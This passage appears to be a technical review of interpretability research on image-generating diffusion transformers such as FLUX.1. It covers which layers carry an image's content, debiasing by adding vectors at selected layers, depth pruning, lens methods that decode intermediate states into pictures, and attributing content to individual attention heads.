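$$c_{ij} = \Big\lVert \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\, W^h_O \Big\rVert_2,$$

where $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the text token's value, and $W^h_O$ is the matrix that writes the head's output back to the stream. The attention weight alone would be misleading, since a token can receive a lot of attention and pass on very little. Averaging over image tokens, prompts and seeds gives one score per block, and the $K$ highest-scoring blocks are the candidates.

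To test the $K$ candidate blocks, the team regenerated the image but gave those blocks a neutral prompt, "a character walking through a desert". If Batman disappeared, those blocks were needed to generate him.

The number of blocks required varies widely. PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, could recognisably reproduce the styles of 156 artists. That number fell to 109 with the neutral prompt in two blocks, 32 with four, 8 with six, and none with twelve. Flat, abstract styles such as Patrick Caulfield's disappeared after only a few blocks, while Van Gogh's took about twelve. In FLUX, two blocks were enough to weaken copyrighted characters noticeably. Landmarks and celebrities also needed few blocks, but animals were affected much less, which suggests that knowledge of animals is spread over more of the network.

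For FLUX, Zarei and colleagues show only a heatmap of how often each of the 57 blocks falls in the top 40% (about 23 blocks). That is too coarse to compare with the ten vital layers.

The low block count for characters in FLUX may also be misleading. In PixArt-α, every block receives the same fixed prompt embeddings, so substituting a neutral prompt in one block changes only that block's text input. In FLUX, the text tokens have their own residual stream. If neutral text replaces the original at block 5 and the method does not restore the original afterwards, every later block also receives the neutral text. The description of the method mentions overwriting the text but not restoring it. "Two blocks" could therefore mean that the neutral text was inserted at two points but reached most of the network.

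On PixArt-α, the team compared their ranking with a brute-force search over every run of six adjacent blocks. The best run lowered the style score from 0.848 to 0.767, and the six top-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778. The ranking comes close to the best run with a small fraction of the computation, but since another set of six did slightly better, the selected blocks aren't uniquely responsible for style.

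They then retrained only the selected blocks, again on PixArt-α alone. They updated 9 of the 28 blocks to teach the model a new subject from a few photographs, and 5 to make it forget an artist's style. Updating 5 blocks removed the style about as well as updating the whole model, did less damage to other styles, and used roughly 15–20% less time and about 30% less memory. In the subject experiments, the partly retrained model followed prompts better than the fully retrained one. These results are useful, but they compare the selected blocks only with the whole model. Updating any five blocks limits how far the model can change, so retraining five others might have preserved the other styles just as well.

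### Where gender and race enter the picture

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, searched for the layers where an occupation acquires a gender or a race. They ran FLUX.1-dev twice from the same seed, with prompts that named the same occupation but different genders or races. During the early part of the first run ($t$ from 1.0 to 0.7), they replaced one layer's output for the image tokens with the output from the second run. They scored each layer by how close the result came to the second image:

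$$C(l) = 1 - \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x_l^{\text{patched}},\, x^{\text{target}}\big)$$

"Output" here apparently means the layer's update $R_l$, because replacing the whole state after the last block would reproduce the second run's entire prediction, and the highest score would be at block 56.

The scores peak at layers 2, 18, 26 and 54, which Chen and colleagues call "semantic binding hubs". They use attention patterns to assign the hubs different roles. In layer 2, attention spreads over the whole image, which they link to coarse structure. In layer 18, image tokens attend most strongly to the word that names the gender or race. In layer 54, attention between image tokens is again widespread, which may distribute information from earlier layers. Layer 26 shows little attention activity. Its effect may come from later feed-forward computation, but this is a guess.

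Swapping content between runs is better evidence than bypassing a layer, because the later blocks still receive the kind of update they would in a normal run. But LPIPS measures the similarity of the whole image, so a layer also scores well if it moves the pose or lighting towards the target. The prompts also state the gender or race explicitly, so the experiment traces how an explicit word affects the image. A stereotype that appears when the prompt says only "a nurse" may arise in other layers.

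The evidence for that case comes from Stable Diffusion 3. With a neutral prompt, the text tokens' states drift early towards those of the stereotyped prompt. Since the neutral prompt doesn't include the stereotyped attribute, Chen and colleagues conclude that the text tokens pick it up from the half-formed image and may then reinforce it. When they altered only the image tokens, the text states moved in the opposite direction, which supports this explanation.

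Training one vector per hub and adding it to the image tokens at those layers in the early steps reduced the bias. On 100 occupations not used in training, the fairness score for gender rose from 0.084 to 0.600. With two groups, this score is twice the share of the rarer group, so that share rose from about 4% to 30%. The score for race rose from 0.164 to 0.489. Agreement with the prompt and image quality fell only slightly. Adding vectors at four of 57 layers was enough to substantially change the gender and race of the people depicted.

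### How far the layer lists agree

The studies of FLUX.1-dev number the layers the same way, so their lists are comparable. The table also includes the blocks where Li and colleagues amplify the text states. They spaced those blocks evenly through a region where amplification helped, so the exact block numbers mean little.

| Study | Criterion | Layers | Shared with the vital set | Expected by chance |
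|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avrahami and colleagues | Bypass changes the image most | 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54, 56 | | |
| Wei and colleagues | Most sensitive to position | 1, 2, 4, 26, 30, 54, 55 | 1, 2, 54 | 1.2 |
| Wei and colleagues | Less sensitive to position | 0, 7, 8, 9, 10, 18, 25, 28, 37, 42, 45, 50, 56 | 0, 18, 25, 28, 56 | 2.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Swapped output moves the image towards the target | 2, 18, 26, 54 | 2, 18, 54 | 0.7 |
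| Li and colleagues | Amplified text improves prompt-following | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 | 2, 17 | 0.9 |

Three of the four hubs are vital layers. Four layers drawn at random would include three or more of the ten vital ones only about 1.5% of the time, so the overlap is probably not due to chance. Layers 2, 18 and 54 stand out in all three measurement studies.

Differences in update size could explain part of this. If some layers make larger updates than others, deleting, disturbing or replacing those updates will change the image more, whatever they contain. Comparing each layer's scores with the size of $R_l$ would test this.

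However, size alone can't explain layer 18. Bypassing it changes the subject and the composition, and swapping its output moves the image towards another gender or race, but scrambling the positions of its image keys does little. All three results would follow if image tokens in layer 18 attended mainly to text tokens, as the attention measurements of Chen and colleagues also suggest. Layer 18 is the last block in which text has its own weights, so training may have led it to pass on the information accumulated in the text stream. Layer 18 is the strongest candidate so far for a FLUX layer with a specific semantic role, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

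The agreement doesn't extend to Stable Diffusion 3, where Chen and colleagues find hubs at layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22. Only layer 0 is also on Avrahami and colleagues' list of vital layers for that model.

### Randomly chosen layers

Two of the studies repeated their intervention at randomly chosen layers. Chen and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3, and Li and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev, where they multiplied the text states by 1.5 at five blocks. The last column gives the improvement from random layers as a share of the improvement from the selected layers.

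| Intervention and score | Unmodified model | Random layers | Selected layers | Share of the gain from random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing, gender | 0.113 | 0.430 | 0.597 | 65% |
| Debiasing, race | 0.176 | 0.506 | 0.656 | 69% |
| Debiasing, gender and race together | 0.156 | 0.398 | 0.494 | 72% |
| Amplified text, colour | 0.732 | 0.762 | 0.780 | 63% |
| Amplified text, shape | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.548 | 29% |
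| Amplified text, spatial relations | 0.294 | 0.312 | 0.328 | 53% |

Selecting layers improves every score, but random layers usually achieve more than half of the gain. If a few layers controlled these attributes, random layers should do almost nothing. The published scores are single numbers, so it is unclear how much they depend on which random layers were drawn.

How the vectors are made matters more than where they are applied. When Chen and colleagues kept the hubs but replaced the trained vectors with the plain difference between the hidden states of two runs, the gender score was 0.090, slightly worse than the unmodified model's.

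An intervention at a few layers can reach most of the network through the residual stream, which helps explain why its location matters less than one might expect. A vector added at block 5 stays in the running total, so every later block receives it. Amplifying text probably works similarly. Layer normalisation cancels the factor of 1.5, so the amplified block computes the same update as it would without amplification. But if the larger state continues down the stream, each later update makes up a smaller share of it, and the text stays closer to its earlier meaning. Five amplifications multiply the original state by $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$. Amplifying at all 57 blocks would multiply it by about ten billion, leaving later updates almost no influence, and the colour score did collapse to 0.236 when Li and colleagues tried this.

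Li and colleagues also compared colour, shape and spatial relations block by block and found similar curves for all three. That counts against the idea that each kind of content has its own layers, at least for these attributes.

### Removing layers permanently

Finding out which layers a model can do without helps developers make it smaller and faster. *TinyFusion* (2024) describes the usual procedure, depth pruning, as removing the layers that seem unimportant and then training the smaller model until its quality recovers. Its own method chooses layers by how well the model is likely to recover after training, which can lead to different choices than judging by the initial drop in quality.

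In *Pluggable Pruning with Contiguous Layer Distillation for Diffusion Transformers*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) removed one, two or three of Qwen-Image's 60 layers without retraining and measured how accurately the model rendered long passages of text. Accuracy usually fell very little, and it fell less when the removed layers were adjacent. If neighbouring layers were backups for each other, removing them together should have reduced accuracy more than removing separate layers. Perhaps removing three adjacent layers gives the rest of the network an unfamiliar input only once, while removing three separate layers does so three times.

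Removing more of the model requires training. Ma and colleagues first fit a linear map to each layer to find runs of layers that something simpler could replace. They then train a single layer to replace each run, and this stage takes 6,000 training steps on eight GPUs. Their 8-billion-parameter version of the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev scores 4% lower than the original on average across several benchmarks. Two other methods that they re-implemented at the same size, including *TinyFusion*, score 13–14% lower.

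Recovery can take a lot of compute. FLUX.1 Lite, another 8-billion-parameter version, took 1,120 hours on H200 GPUs according to *Learnable Sparsity for Vision Generative Models* (2024), and it scores 6% lower than the original in the tests by Ma and colleagues. The learnable sparsity method needs only 10 hours on A100 GPUs to learn what to remove, but it removes 20% of the model instead of a third.

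When Ma and colleagues removed 25 of Qwen-Image's 60 layers, the training method affected the results more than the exact choice of layers. The original model averages 0.894 on three benchmarks. The pruned model reached 0.761 with their choice of layers and ordinary training, in which each replacement layer is trained on the imperfect output of the ones before it. It reached 0.848 with the same layers when each replacement was given the original model's clean input during training. Other ways of choosing the layers changed the score by only a few hundredths.

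*NanoFLUX* trains a small model to imitate FLUX.1-schnell. It replaces 15 consecutive single-stream blocks, whose states were very similar, with one block that has their averaged weights. This reduces the number of single-stream blocks from 38 to 24. The results were comparable to those of the full schnell model, and averaging the blocks worked better than deleting them.

These results show that many middle layers are replaceable, but those layers may still carry content. Retraining changes the remaining layers' weights, so they may have learned to do what the removed layers did. Even the smallest of these models has more than twice as many blocks as the vital set.

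### Maps of other models

Li and colleagues blanked out the text in Qwen-Image and found that the model depends mainly on its first and last few layers. They also found that later layers can compensate for a disturbance in the middle. When they removed one block at a time from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, block 35 of 38 stood out. In FLUX.1-dev, blanking the text did the most harm in the early blocks, so they infer that the early blocks handle most of the semantics and the late blocks handle the fine detail.

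*TReFT* (2025) reports nearly the opposite order for a model adapted to turn one image into another in a single step. When the model turns a horse into a zebra, the states change only slightly through the first 30 blocks, and the zebra begins to emerge in the last 8. The evidence is one visualisation, and the task differs because the early blocks receive a finished picture of a horse instead of noise. Still, it suggests that the layers where content changes depend on the task, and that a fixed list of vital layers won't hold for every task.

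The FLUX.1 layer numbers won't carry over to FLUX.2, which has a different mix of blocks, but FLUX.2 is a good test of the explanation for layer 18. If that layer matters because it is the last with separate text weights, its counterpart should be block 7 in FLUX.2 dev and block 4 in the 4-billion-parameter klein model.

### The claim as worded

The evidence doesn't support the claim that a few vital layers control most of an image's semantics. A few layers are indispensable to FLUX.1-dev, and one of them, layer 18, probably plays a particular role in moving content from the prompt to the image. Intervening at four or five layers can also substantially change a chosen attribute. But intervening at randomly chosen layers often produces more than half that effect, and some content, such as animals, seems to be spread across many layers.

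The claim that a few layers control "most of an image's semantics" remains untested, because each experiment changes only one attribute or one kind of edit. A direct test would generate images from the prompts "a dog on a beach" and "a cat in a kitchen" with the same seed, swapping the updates of the ten vital layers between the runs. If this turned the dog on a beach into a cat in a kitchen, while swapping ten random layers left it a dog on a beach, the claim would be about right. I doubt FLUX.1 would show this result, given how well random layers have done so far.

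## Decoding intermediate layers into pictures

The experiments so far alter something inside the network to see how the finished picture changes. A lens instead leaves the network unaltered and feeds the state from partway through directly to the final layer. This gives the output the model would produce if the remaining blocks added nothing. In Flux, this would yield one picture per block, so a researcher could look for the depth at which a dog, or its fur, first appears.

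### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The method comes from language models. In 2020 a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist described it in *interpreting GPT*, using OpenAI's GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and keeps 1,600 numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, or logit, for each of 50,257 vocabulary entries. The logit lens applies the same two operations to the state $h_l$ of an earlier layer:

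$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LN}(h_l)\,W_U$$

In GPT-2, the first layers often decode to nonsense or to words of roughly the right kind. The guesses then improve and are often close to the final answer well before the last layer. For example, when the model had to complete "aut" in a text that continues "an autoregressive", an intermediate layer's best guess was "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive".

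The architecture doesn't guarantee readable guesses. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, but the lens would return gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to its input, so keeping the existing format is easier than changing it, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over one big one.

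Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens gives poor results on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model. In the last two, the top prediction in more than half the layers is often the input token. The lens also systematically favours some words. At most layers of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the average word frequencies in its predictions differ from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differ by 0.0068 bits.

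Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. The later layers' updates don't average to zero, so leaving them out removes a constant that the final layer expects. The format of the states also drifts with depth, partly because a few dimensions with very large values appear at some layers and not at others. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix and a learned vector for each layer:

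$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to match the model's final prediction rather than the true next word, so it doesn't push the lens to learn information the model lacks. The tuned lens predicts text better than the logit lens at every depth tested. When the directions the lens relied on most were removed from the model's states, the model's output tended to change disproportionately, which suggests that the lens and the model use similar information.

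Without such a test, a lens reading is only correlational, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. A word may be decodable at layer 10 even if the model never uses it there. According to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may also overwrite the top guess, and information the model relies on may never appear as the top guess.

### A lens for a model that outputs velocity

Flux has no vocabulary, but its final layer has the same form: a normalisation followed by a linear map. Let $X_{l+1}^{\text{img}}$ be the image tokens' states after block $l$. The final layer turns them into a velocity:

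$$v_l = W_{\text{out}}\big[(1+s(e))\odot \mathrm{LN}(X_{l+1}^{\text{img}}) + b(e)\big]$$

Here $s$ and $b$ are the final layer's scale and shift, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is its linear map. The modulation vector $e$ must be the one for the current step and prompt. After the last block, $v_{56}$ is the model's actual output $\hat v$.

A velocity doesn't look like anything, so the lens needs one more step. Like the full network's $\hat v$, each $v_l$ gives an estimate of the clean latent,

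$$\hat x_0^{(l)} = x_t - t\,v_l,$$

which the autoencoder's decoder turns into a picture.

For example, if one coordinate has clean value $x_0=2$ and noise $\varepsilon=-1$, then at time $t=0.6$ its noisy value is $0.4\times 2 + 0.6\times(-1) = 0.2$, and its true velocity is $-1-2=-3$. The true velocity gives the estimate $0.2 + 0.6\times 3 = 2$, which is the clean value. If the state after some middle block gives a velocity of $-2$, the estimate is $0.2 + 0.6\times 2 = 1.4$.

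The velocity is off by 1 and the estimate by 0.6. In general, the picture from block $l$ differs from the full network's picture by $t$ times the difference in velocity:

$$\hat x_0^{(l)} - \hat x_0 = t\,(\hat v - v_l)$$

Errors in the velocity therefore matter less as sampling proceeds. The table keeps the clean value and noise fixed and changes only the time.

| Time $t$ | Noisy value $x_t$ | Estimate if the velocity is 0 | Estimate if the velocity is −2 | Estimate if the velocity is −3 (correct) |
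|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.95 | 2 |

At $t=0.05$, a velocity of zero gives 1.85, nearly the right answer. A zero velocity returns $x_t$, which by then is 95% finished image. A layer that had computed nothing useful would still produce a clear picture of a dog, because the dog was already in the input. The control is to decode $x_t$ and compare it with the lens pictures, since only what they add to it can come from the blocks.

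Comparing velocities instead of pictures avoids this problem but introduces a similar one. Suppose the entries of $x_0$ have mean 0 and variance 1, like the noise, and are independent of it. A guess that just multiplies $x_t$ by the best constant then accounts for this share of the velocity's variance:

$$\frac{(2t-1)^2}{2\,\big(t^2+(1-t)^2\big)}$$

The share of the velocity that a lens could match by copying its input is zero at $t=0.5$ and one half at $t=0$ and $t=1$. Near $t=1$ the input is almost pure noise, which makes up half of the velocity. Near $t=0$ the input is almost entirely the image, which makes up the other half. So near either end, a lens on block 0 could match about half of the velocity by copying, and a fair test would measure how much better each block does than copying the input.

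An untrained lens could also do worse than predicting a velocity of zero, because layer normalisation scales every state to the same size. A small early state in the wrong format therefore produces a full-sized wrong velocity. The decoded picture would look corrupted, even though the block's state may contain plenty of information about the image.

A tuned lens for Flux would learn $A_l$ and $b_l$ by minimising the squared difference between the resulting velocity and $\hat v$. Each $A_l$ would have $3{,}072^2$, or about 9.4 million, entries. A direct map from state to velocity would need fewer than 200,000, because Flux outputs only 64 numbers per token. Belrose and colleagues advise against learning a new output matrix for each layer because it trains more slowly than a translator like $A_l$, but their output matrices have a column for every word in the vocabulary. Modulation is the bigger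 complication because a map fitted at one step may not work at another.

### Layers and denoising steps

Users of image generators often see a preview sharpen during sampling. Each preview looks much like the output of a lens, but it is the estimate $x_t - t\,\hat v$ from a full pass through all 57 blocks. Successive previews therefore show how the estimate changes between sampling steps, but not where in the network it arises.

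Over 28 steps, the lens would produce 1,596 pictures, one for each block computation. The 28 pictures from the last block are the previews. The normal run already produces all the states, so most of the extra computation is in decoding the pictures.

The previews settle partly for an arithmetic reason. Between one step and the next, as *Which Tokens to Merge?* (2026) derives for FLUX, the preview changes by

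$$\hat x_0(t-\Delta) - \hat x_0(t) = (t-\Delta)\,\big(\hat v(t) - \hat v(t-\Delta)\big).$$

The factor multiplying the velocity shrinks to zero, so the preview must stop changing at the end of sampling even if the velocity is still changing. *DiTailed* (Taioli, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP embeddings to measure how similar an image-editing model's previews are to its finished edits. The similarity is high early in sampling (0.723 at $t=1$), and the paper notes that the later rise to 1 follows from how the preview is constructed.

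*TACIT* (2026) also inspects steps. Its small diffusion transformer turns a picture of an unsolved maze into a picture of the solution in ten steps, and the paper treats the intermediate pictures as a record of the model's reasoning. All eight blocks run at every step, so these pictures cannot show where in the network any part of the solution is computed.

Some language models generate text by denoising a whole passage over several steps. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) already applies the logit lens to four such models at every layer and every step, and records the share of positions where the decoded word matches the final one. For two of the models, it also tests the form of lens that Flux would need, which uses the whole output head, including a normalisation that depends on the noise level.

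### Whether early states suit the final layer

A lens needs early states that suit the final layer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Layer Information Routing in Diffusion Transformers*, made measurements that bear on this, although not in Flux. They used SiT-XL/2, a 28-block transformer that generates images from a class label, and averaged over 4,096 ImageNet samples. They report three findings:

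- **Growing states.** The typical size of an entry in the residual stream rises from about 15.5 after the first block to about 1,576 after the last, a factor of roughly 100.
- **Shrinking gradients.** The gradient of the training loss with respect to the state drops sharply after the first five blocks, by more than a factor of ten, and stays near zero from there on.
- **Similar neighbours.** In the deeper part of the network, the states before and after a block have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

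The first two findings probably overlap. Every block normalises its input, so when the state is 100 times as large, a change of fixed size has about a hundredth of the effect, which alone would make the gradient fall.

The growth is a problem for using a lens on early blocks. The state after block 1 is about 1% as large as the final state, so nearly everything the final layer normally receives comes from later updates. If Flux behaves the same way, a lens on its first blocks would give the final layer an input very unlike its usual one.

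The similarity between neighbours looks more encouraging because it suggests that pictures from adjacent deep blocks would resemble each other. But a middle state could still have little in common with the final one. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so four such turns in the same direction would take a state past a right angle. A few dominant dimensions can also keep the cosine high while the rest of the vector changes. The cosine alone therefore doesn't establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that neighbouring blocks are largely redundant.

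They also estimated how much the loss depends on each earlier update and found that the pattern changes with the noise level, so they replaced the plain residual sum with a learned weighted mix of earlier outputs. This improved FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, from 9.67 to 7.56 (lower is better). In such a network, the state would no longer be a running total, so feeding it to the final layer would not be the same as deleting the later updates.

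### What researchers have decoded in Flux

No published work appears to apply Flux's final layer to the intermediate states of its image tokens. The closest experiments decode other tokens.

Taioli and colleagues studied editing models, which take the source photograph as a second set of image tokens beside the noisy ones. The network processes both sets through the last layer but computes the velocity from the noisy tokens alone. The team decoded the unused source-token outputs at several denoising steps. In FLUX.1 Kontext, the editing version of FLUX.1, and in FLUX.2 dev, these outputs show the source photograph at all of those steps. In two versions of Qwen-Image-Edit, they show a prediction of the finished edit, even when $t$ is close to 1.

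The published evidence for this contrast is a set of example pictures, all from the last layer. They show which tokens hold the forecast but not the depth at which it forms. Taioli and colleagues then trained the models to put the target image into these tokens. This lowered FID only slightly, from 31.68 to 31.26 for FLUX.1 Kontext and from 26.48 to 25.91 for Qwen-Image-Edit, whose baseline had a standard deviation of 0.86 across training runs.

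*Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* studies how a reference image influences an edit in FLUX.2. One of its three methods, *T2I Lens*, decodes the text tokens into pictures. The researchers run an edit, such as adding a traffic cone to a photograph of a parking garage, and save the text tokens' states after a chosen block. They then start a new text-to-image run with an empty prompt and no reference image, and replace its input text with the saved states. The instruction doesn't mention a garage, so if one appears in the new picture, the text tokens must have got information about it from the photograph.

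Unlike the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and needs a state that resembles the network's output, *T2I Lens* sends the state through the whole network again and needs one that resembles the network's text input. Text states from the middle of FLUX.2 still work as input, even though nothing in training requires them to.

The reference scene and style become clear around the sixth to eighth double-stream block of the 9-billion-parameter klein model, and the researchers use the eighth. In later blocks the pictures get worse, and the parking garage disappears. The information may be gone by then, or the states may differ too much from the input format, but the lens cannot show which. For colour, the researchers take the states from the tenth single-stream block, insert them at the same block of the new run, and generate in one step.

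The other two methods test whether the model uses the information in the text tokens. One, attention knockout, prevents one group of tokens from attending to another at every layer. The other copies text states from one edit into another that has the same instruction but a different reference image. The table gives the share of cases in which each result occurred, as judged by Claude Opus 4.7.

| Intervention | Result counted | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
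|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode text states with *T2I Lens* | Reference's property appears | 100% | 91.8% | 0% |
| Stop text tokens attending to the reference | Property is lost | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| Stop image tokens attending to the reference | Property is lost | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| Copy all text states from another edit | Other reference's property appears | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Copy only the padding tokens | Other reference's property appears | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0% |
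| Copy only the instruction's tokens | Other reference's property appears | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

When the edit adds or removes an object, *T2I Lens* recovers some distinctive aspect of the reference scene in 76.8% and 69.0% of cases.

The three methods agree that the text tokens pick up colour and style from the reference and pass them on to the image. The text tokens hold these properties almost entirely in the padding, the filler tokens that bring a short prompt up to the standard length. A person's identity mostly travels directly from the reference tokens to the image tokens. The study's claim that identity bypasses the text tokens entirely is too strong, because cutting the text route still destroyed identity in 45.6% of cases. The direct route fits the finding of Taioli and colleagues that Flux's reference tokens still hold the source photograph at the last layer, where image tokens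 could read its exact details.

The researchers also blocked the reference image's direct route to the image tokens up to a certain block, then removed the reference image altogether. In their examples, the style survived if the removal came after the eighth double-stream block, and the colour if it came after the tenth single-stream block. *T2I Lens* had identified the same blocks, so the lens seems to locate the transfer correctly. If the 9-billion-parameter klein has eight double-stream blocks, as FLUX.2 dev does, the eighth is the last and corresponds to layer 18 in FLUX.1. The result would then support the idea that the text stream passes on accumulated information there.

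### Using an image generator to decode other networks

*T2I Lens* adapts the Diffusion Lens, which Toker and colleagues introduced in 2024 to study text encoders such as T5. The Diffusion Lens takes the encoder's state at an intermediate layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and generates a picture from the result. The picture shows how far the encoder's interpretation of the prompt has progressed by that layer. The method uses the denoising network only to produce the picture and does not examine that network's own layers.

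*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to the 48-block CLIP image encoder in the generator Kandinsky 2.2. The decoded pictures begin to resemble the input image at around layer 30. The paper reports that the method gives meaningful pictures from layer 0 in text encoders.

The Diffusion Lens worked less well on the output of a single attention head, where many of the pictures looked alike and bore no relation to the input. So Takatsuki and colleagues developed the Diffusion Steering Lens. They run the encoder on a real image and on random noise, which gives a component's output two values, $x$ and $x^*$. They then exaggerate the difference:

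$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*), \qquad \alpha = 100$$

Every later attention head and feed-forward layer keeps the output it had on the noise image, so only the chosen component's direct contribution reaches the end of the encoder, and the generator turns it into a picture.

Takatsuki and colleagues tested the decoded pictures by pasting an object, such as a flower, onto photographs. A vision-language model picked out the heads whose pictures showed the flower, and the team removed those heads' outputs one after another. This moved the encoder's output back towards its output for the original photograph, much further than removing randomly chosen heads did, and nearly as far as removing heads found by a search that measured each head's effect directly. The study uses only eight ImageNet photographs, and the team warns that exaggerating a component so strongly may change what it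 represents.

They also warn that the generator can introduce artefacts, a problem for every method in this family. An image generator fills in whatever its input leaves open, so it produces a plausible picture from almost anything. In one example from *T2I Lens*, the reference photograph showed an Asian man. The lens drew an Asian man from the eighth block's states but a white man from much earlier or later ones, presumably because of the generator's defaults. Flux's own final layer is a single linear map after a normalisation, so it can fill in much less, and a poor state would tend to give a visibly poor picture.

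### Models trained to give an early answer

Some researchers train diffusion transformers to produce pictures from their middle layers, usually to save time. *AdaDiff* (2023) adds an output layer at each depth, along with a small module that estimates the early prediction's error. According to *DuoDiff* (2024), the network stops at the first layer where this estimate falls below a threshold. The module is necessary because predicted noise, unlike a list of word probabilities, has no built-in measure of confidence.

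*A Simple Early Exiting Framework for Accelerated Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2024) fixes in advance how many blocks to drop at each sampling step and fine-tunes the network to suit that schedule. Dropping more blocks in the early, noisy steps still gave a clear picture of a dog, but dropping more in the later, cleaner steps left the dog barely recognisable. The later steps therefore need the depth more. A wrong velocity there does little harm to the preview, but small errors add up over many steps.

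This framework saves a moderate amount of time. In a comparison in *Dynamic Diffusion Transformer* (2024), it made the class-conditional model DiT-XL 1.34 times as fast with almost no change in FID (9.09 against 9.08), or 1.39 times as fast with an FID of 9.39. The paper's own method made the model 1.73 times as fast with an FID of 8.95.

The network in *LoopFit* (2026) applies the same blocks repeatedly within a step and, without decoding anything, stops when the latest update is small relative to the state. It averages only the largest tenth of the updates across image patches, so a change confined to a few patches still counts. A similar measurement in Flux would take little compute and could be used alongside a lens, although a small update in a direction that strongly affects the output can matter more than a large one that the final layer discards.

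Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself*, use the early answer to improve the final one. They add an output layer partway through the network and train it together with the rest. During sampling they push the result away from the early prediction $v_i$, which is weaker than the final prediction $v_f$:

$$\tilde v = v_i + w\,(v_f - v_i), \qquad w > 1$$

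This is the same idea as guidance by skipping a layer, but both predictions come from one run of the network. Several positions were tested in SiT-B/2, a 12-block model, with $w=1.5$.

| Block with the extra output | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.02 | |
| 2 | 30.45 | 20.39 |
| 4 | 30.60 | 19.02 |
| 6 | 34.15 | 25.04 |
| 8 | 38.05 | 34.05 |
| 10 | 36.37 | 35.58 |

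An output after block 4 helps most. After block 10, the early prediction is probably so close to the final one that the difference is of little use. Since moving away from the early prediction helps, the blocks after the fourth evidently still improve it. Zhou and colleagues also found that the guidance is useful at high and middle noise levels but unnecessary at low ones, where the two predictions imply nearly the same picture.

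Training with the extra output changes the network. With an output after block 2, the model's final images improved even without guidance, and with one after block 8 they got worse. The early blocks had learned to produce a usable prediction because the training rewarded it. FLUX.1's published training objective contains no such reward, so these results don't establish that a lens on an early block of Flux would show a rough version of the final image.

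## Attributing image content to attention heads

A lens decodes everything added to the residual stream up to a given block. Each block's attention update is itself a sum over heads, so a researcher can also calculate what each individual head adds to the predicted velocity. FLUX.1 has 1,368 heads, 24 in each of its 57 blocks.

### One head's share of the velocity

For image token $i$, head $h$ averages the values of all tokens, weighted by attention:

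$$o_i^h = \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, v_j^h$$

This output has 128 numbers. The block puts the 24 outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, the output projection. The first 128 rows of the matrix multiply only the first head's output, the next 128 rows only the second head's, and so on. If $W_O^h$ is the strip of rows for head $h$, the attention update is a sum of 24 separate products (plus a constant if the projection has a bias). The gate scales every product in the same way, so head $h$ adds

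$$c_i^h = g(e)\odot \big(o_i^h\, W_O^h\big)$$

to the stream. In single-stream blocks the strips come from the attention part of the shared matrix. Since $o_i^h$ is a sum over tokens, one can also divide $c_i^h$ further, for example to find how much of it came from the word "cat".

Like a whole block, a head has an exact share of the velocity if $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation in the final normalisation, stays fixed at its value in the actual run. This share is the head's direct effect:

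$$d_i^h = W_{\text{out}}\!\left[(1+s(e))\odot \frac{c_i^h - \mathrm{mean}(c_i^h)}{\sigma_i}\right]$$

The direct effects of all the heads, the feed-forward updates and the initial state add up to $\hat v$, apart from constants. Multiplying $d_i^h$ by $-t$ gives the head's share of the estimated clean latent. These shares add up in the latent but not in pixels, because the autoencoder's decoder is nonlinear.

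The direct effect leaves out whatever later blocks do with the head's output. A head in block 5 might mark certain image tokens as part of a dog and add almost nothing to the velocity, while later blocks use that mark to generate fur. Anything a head writes to a text token has a direct effect of zero. The direct effect also leaves out the head's influence on later denoising steps. If the residual stream grows with depth in FLUX.1 as much as it does in SiT-XL/2, early heads will look unimportant simply because $\sigma_i$ is large.

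Even in the last block, a head's direct effect can differ from the effect of removing it. If a head and another component contribute identical vectors that sum to a token's final state, the head's direct effect is half of the velocity, but removing the head would change nothing, for the same reason as with two redundant layers.

### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Direct effects are one of four kinds of evidence about a head. Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what the information is or whether the image depends on it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a head's internal vectors. If it can predict a property, the vectors contain information about that property, though the network may not use it. Removing or amplifying a head and regenerating the image shows the head's total effect, including its effect through later blocks. But as with bypassing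 a block, later blocks may fail on unfamiliar input.

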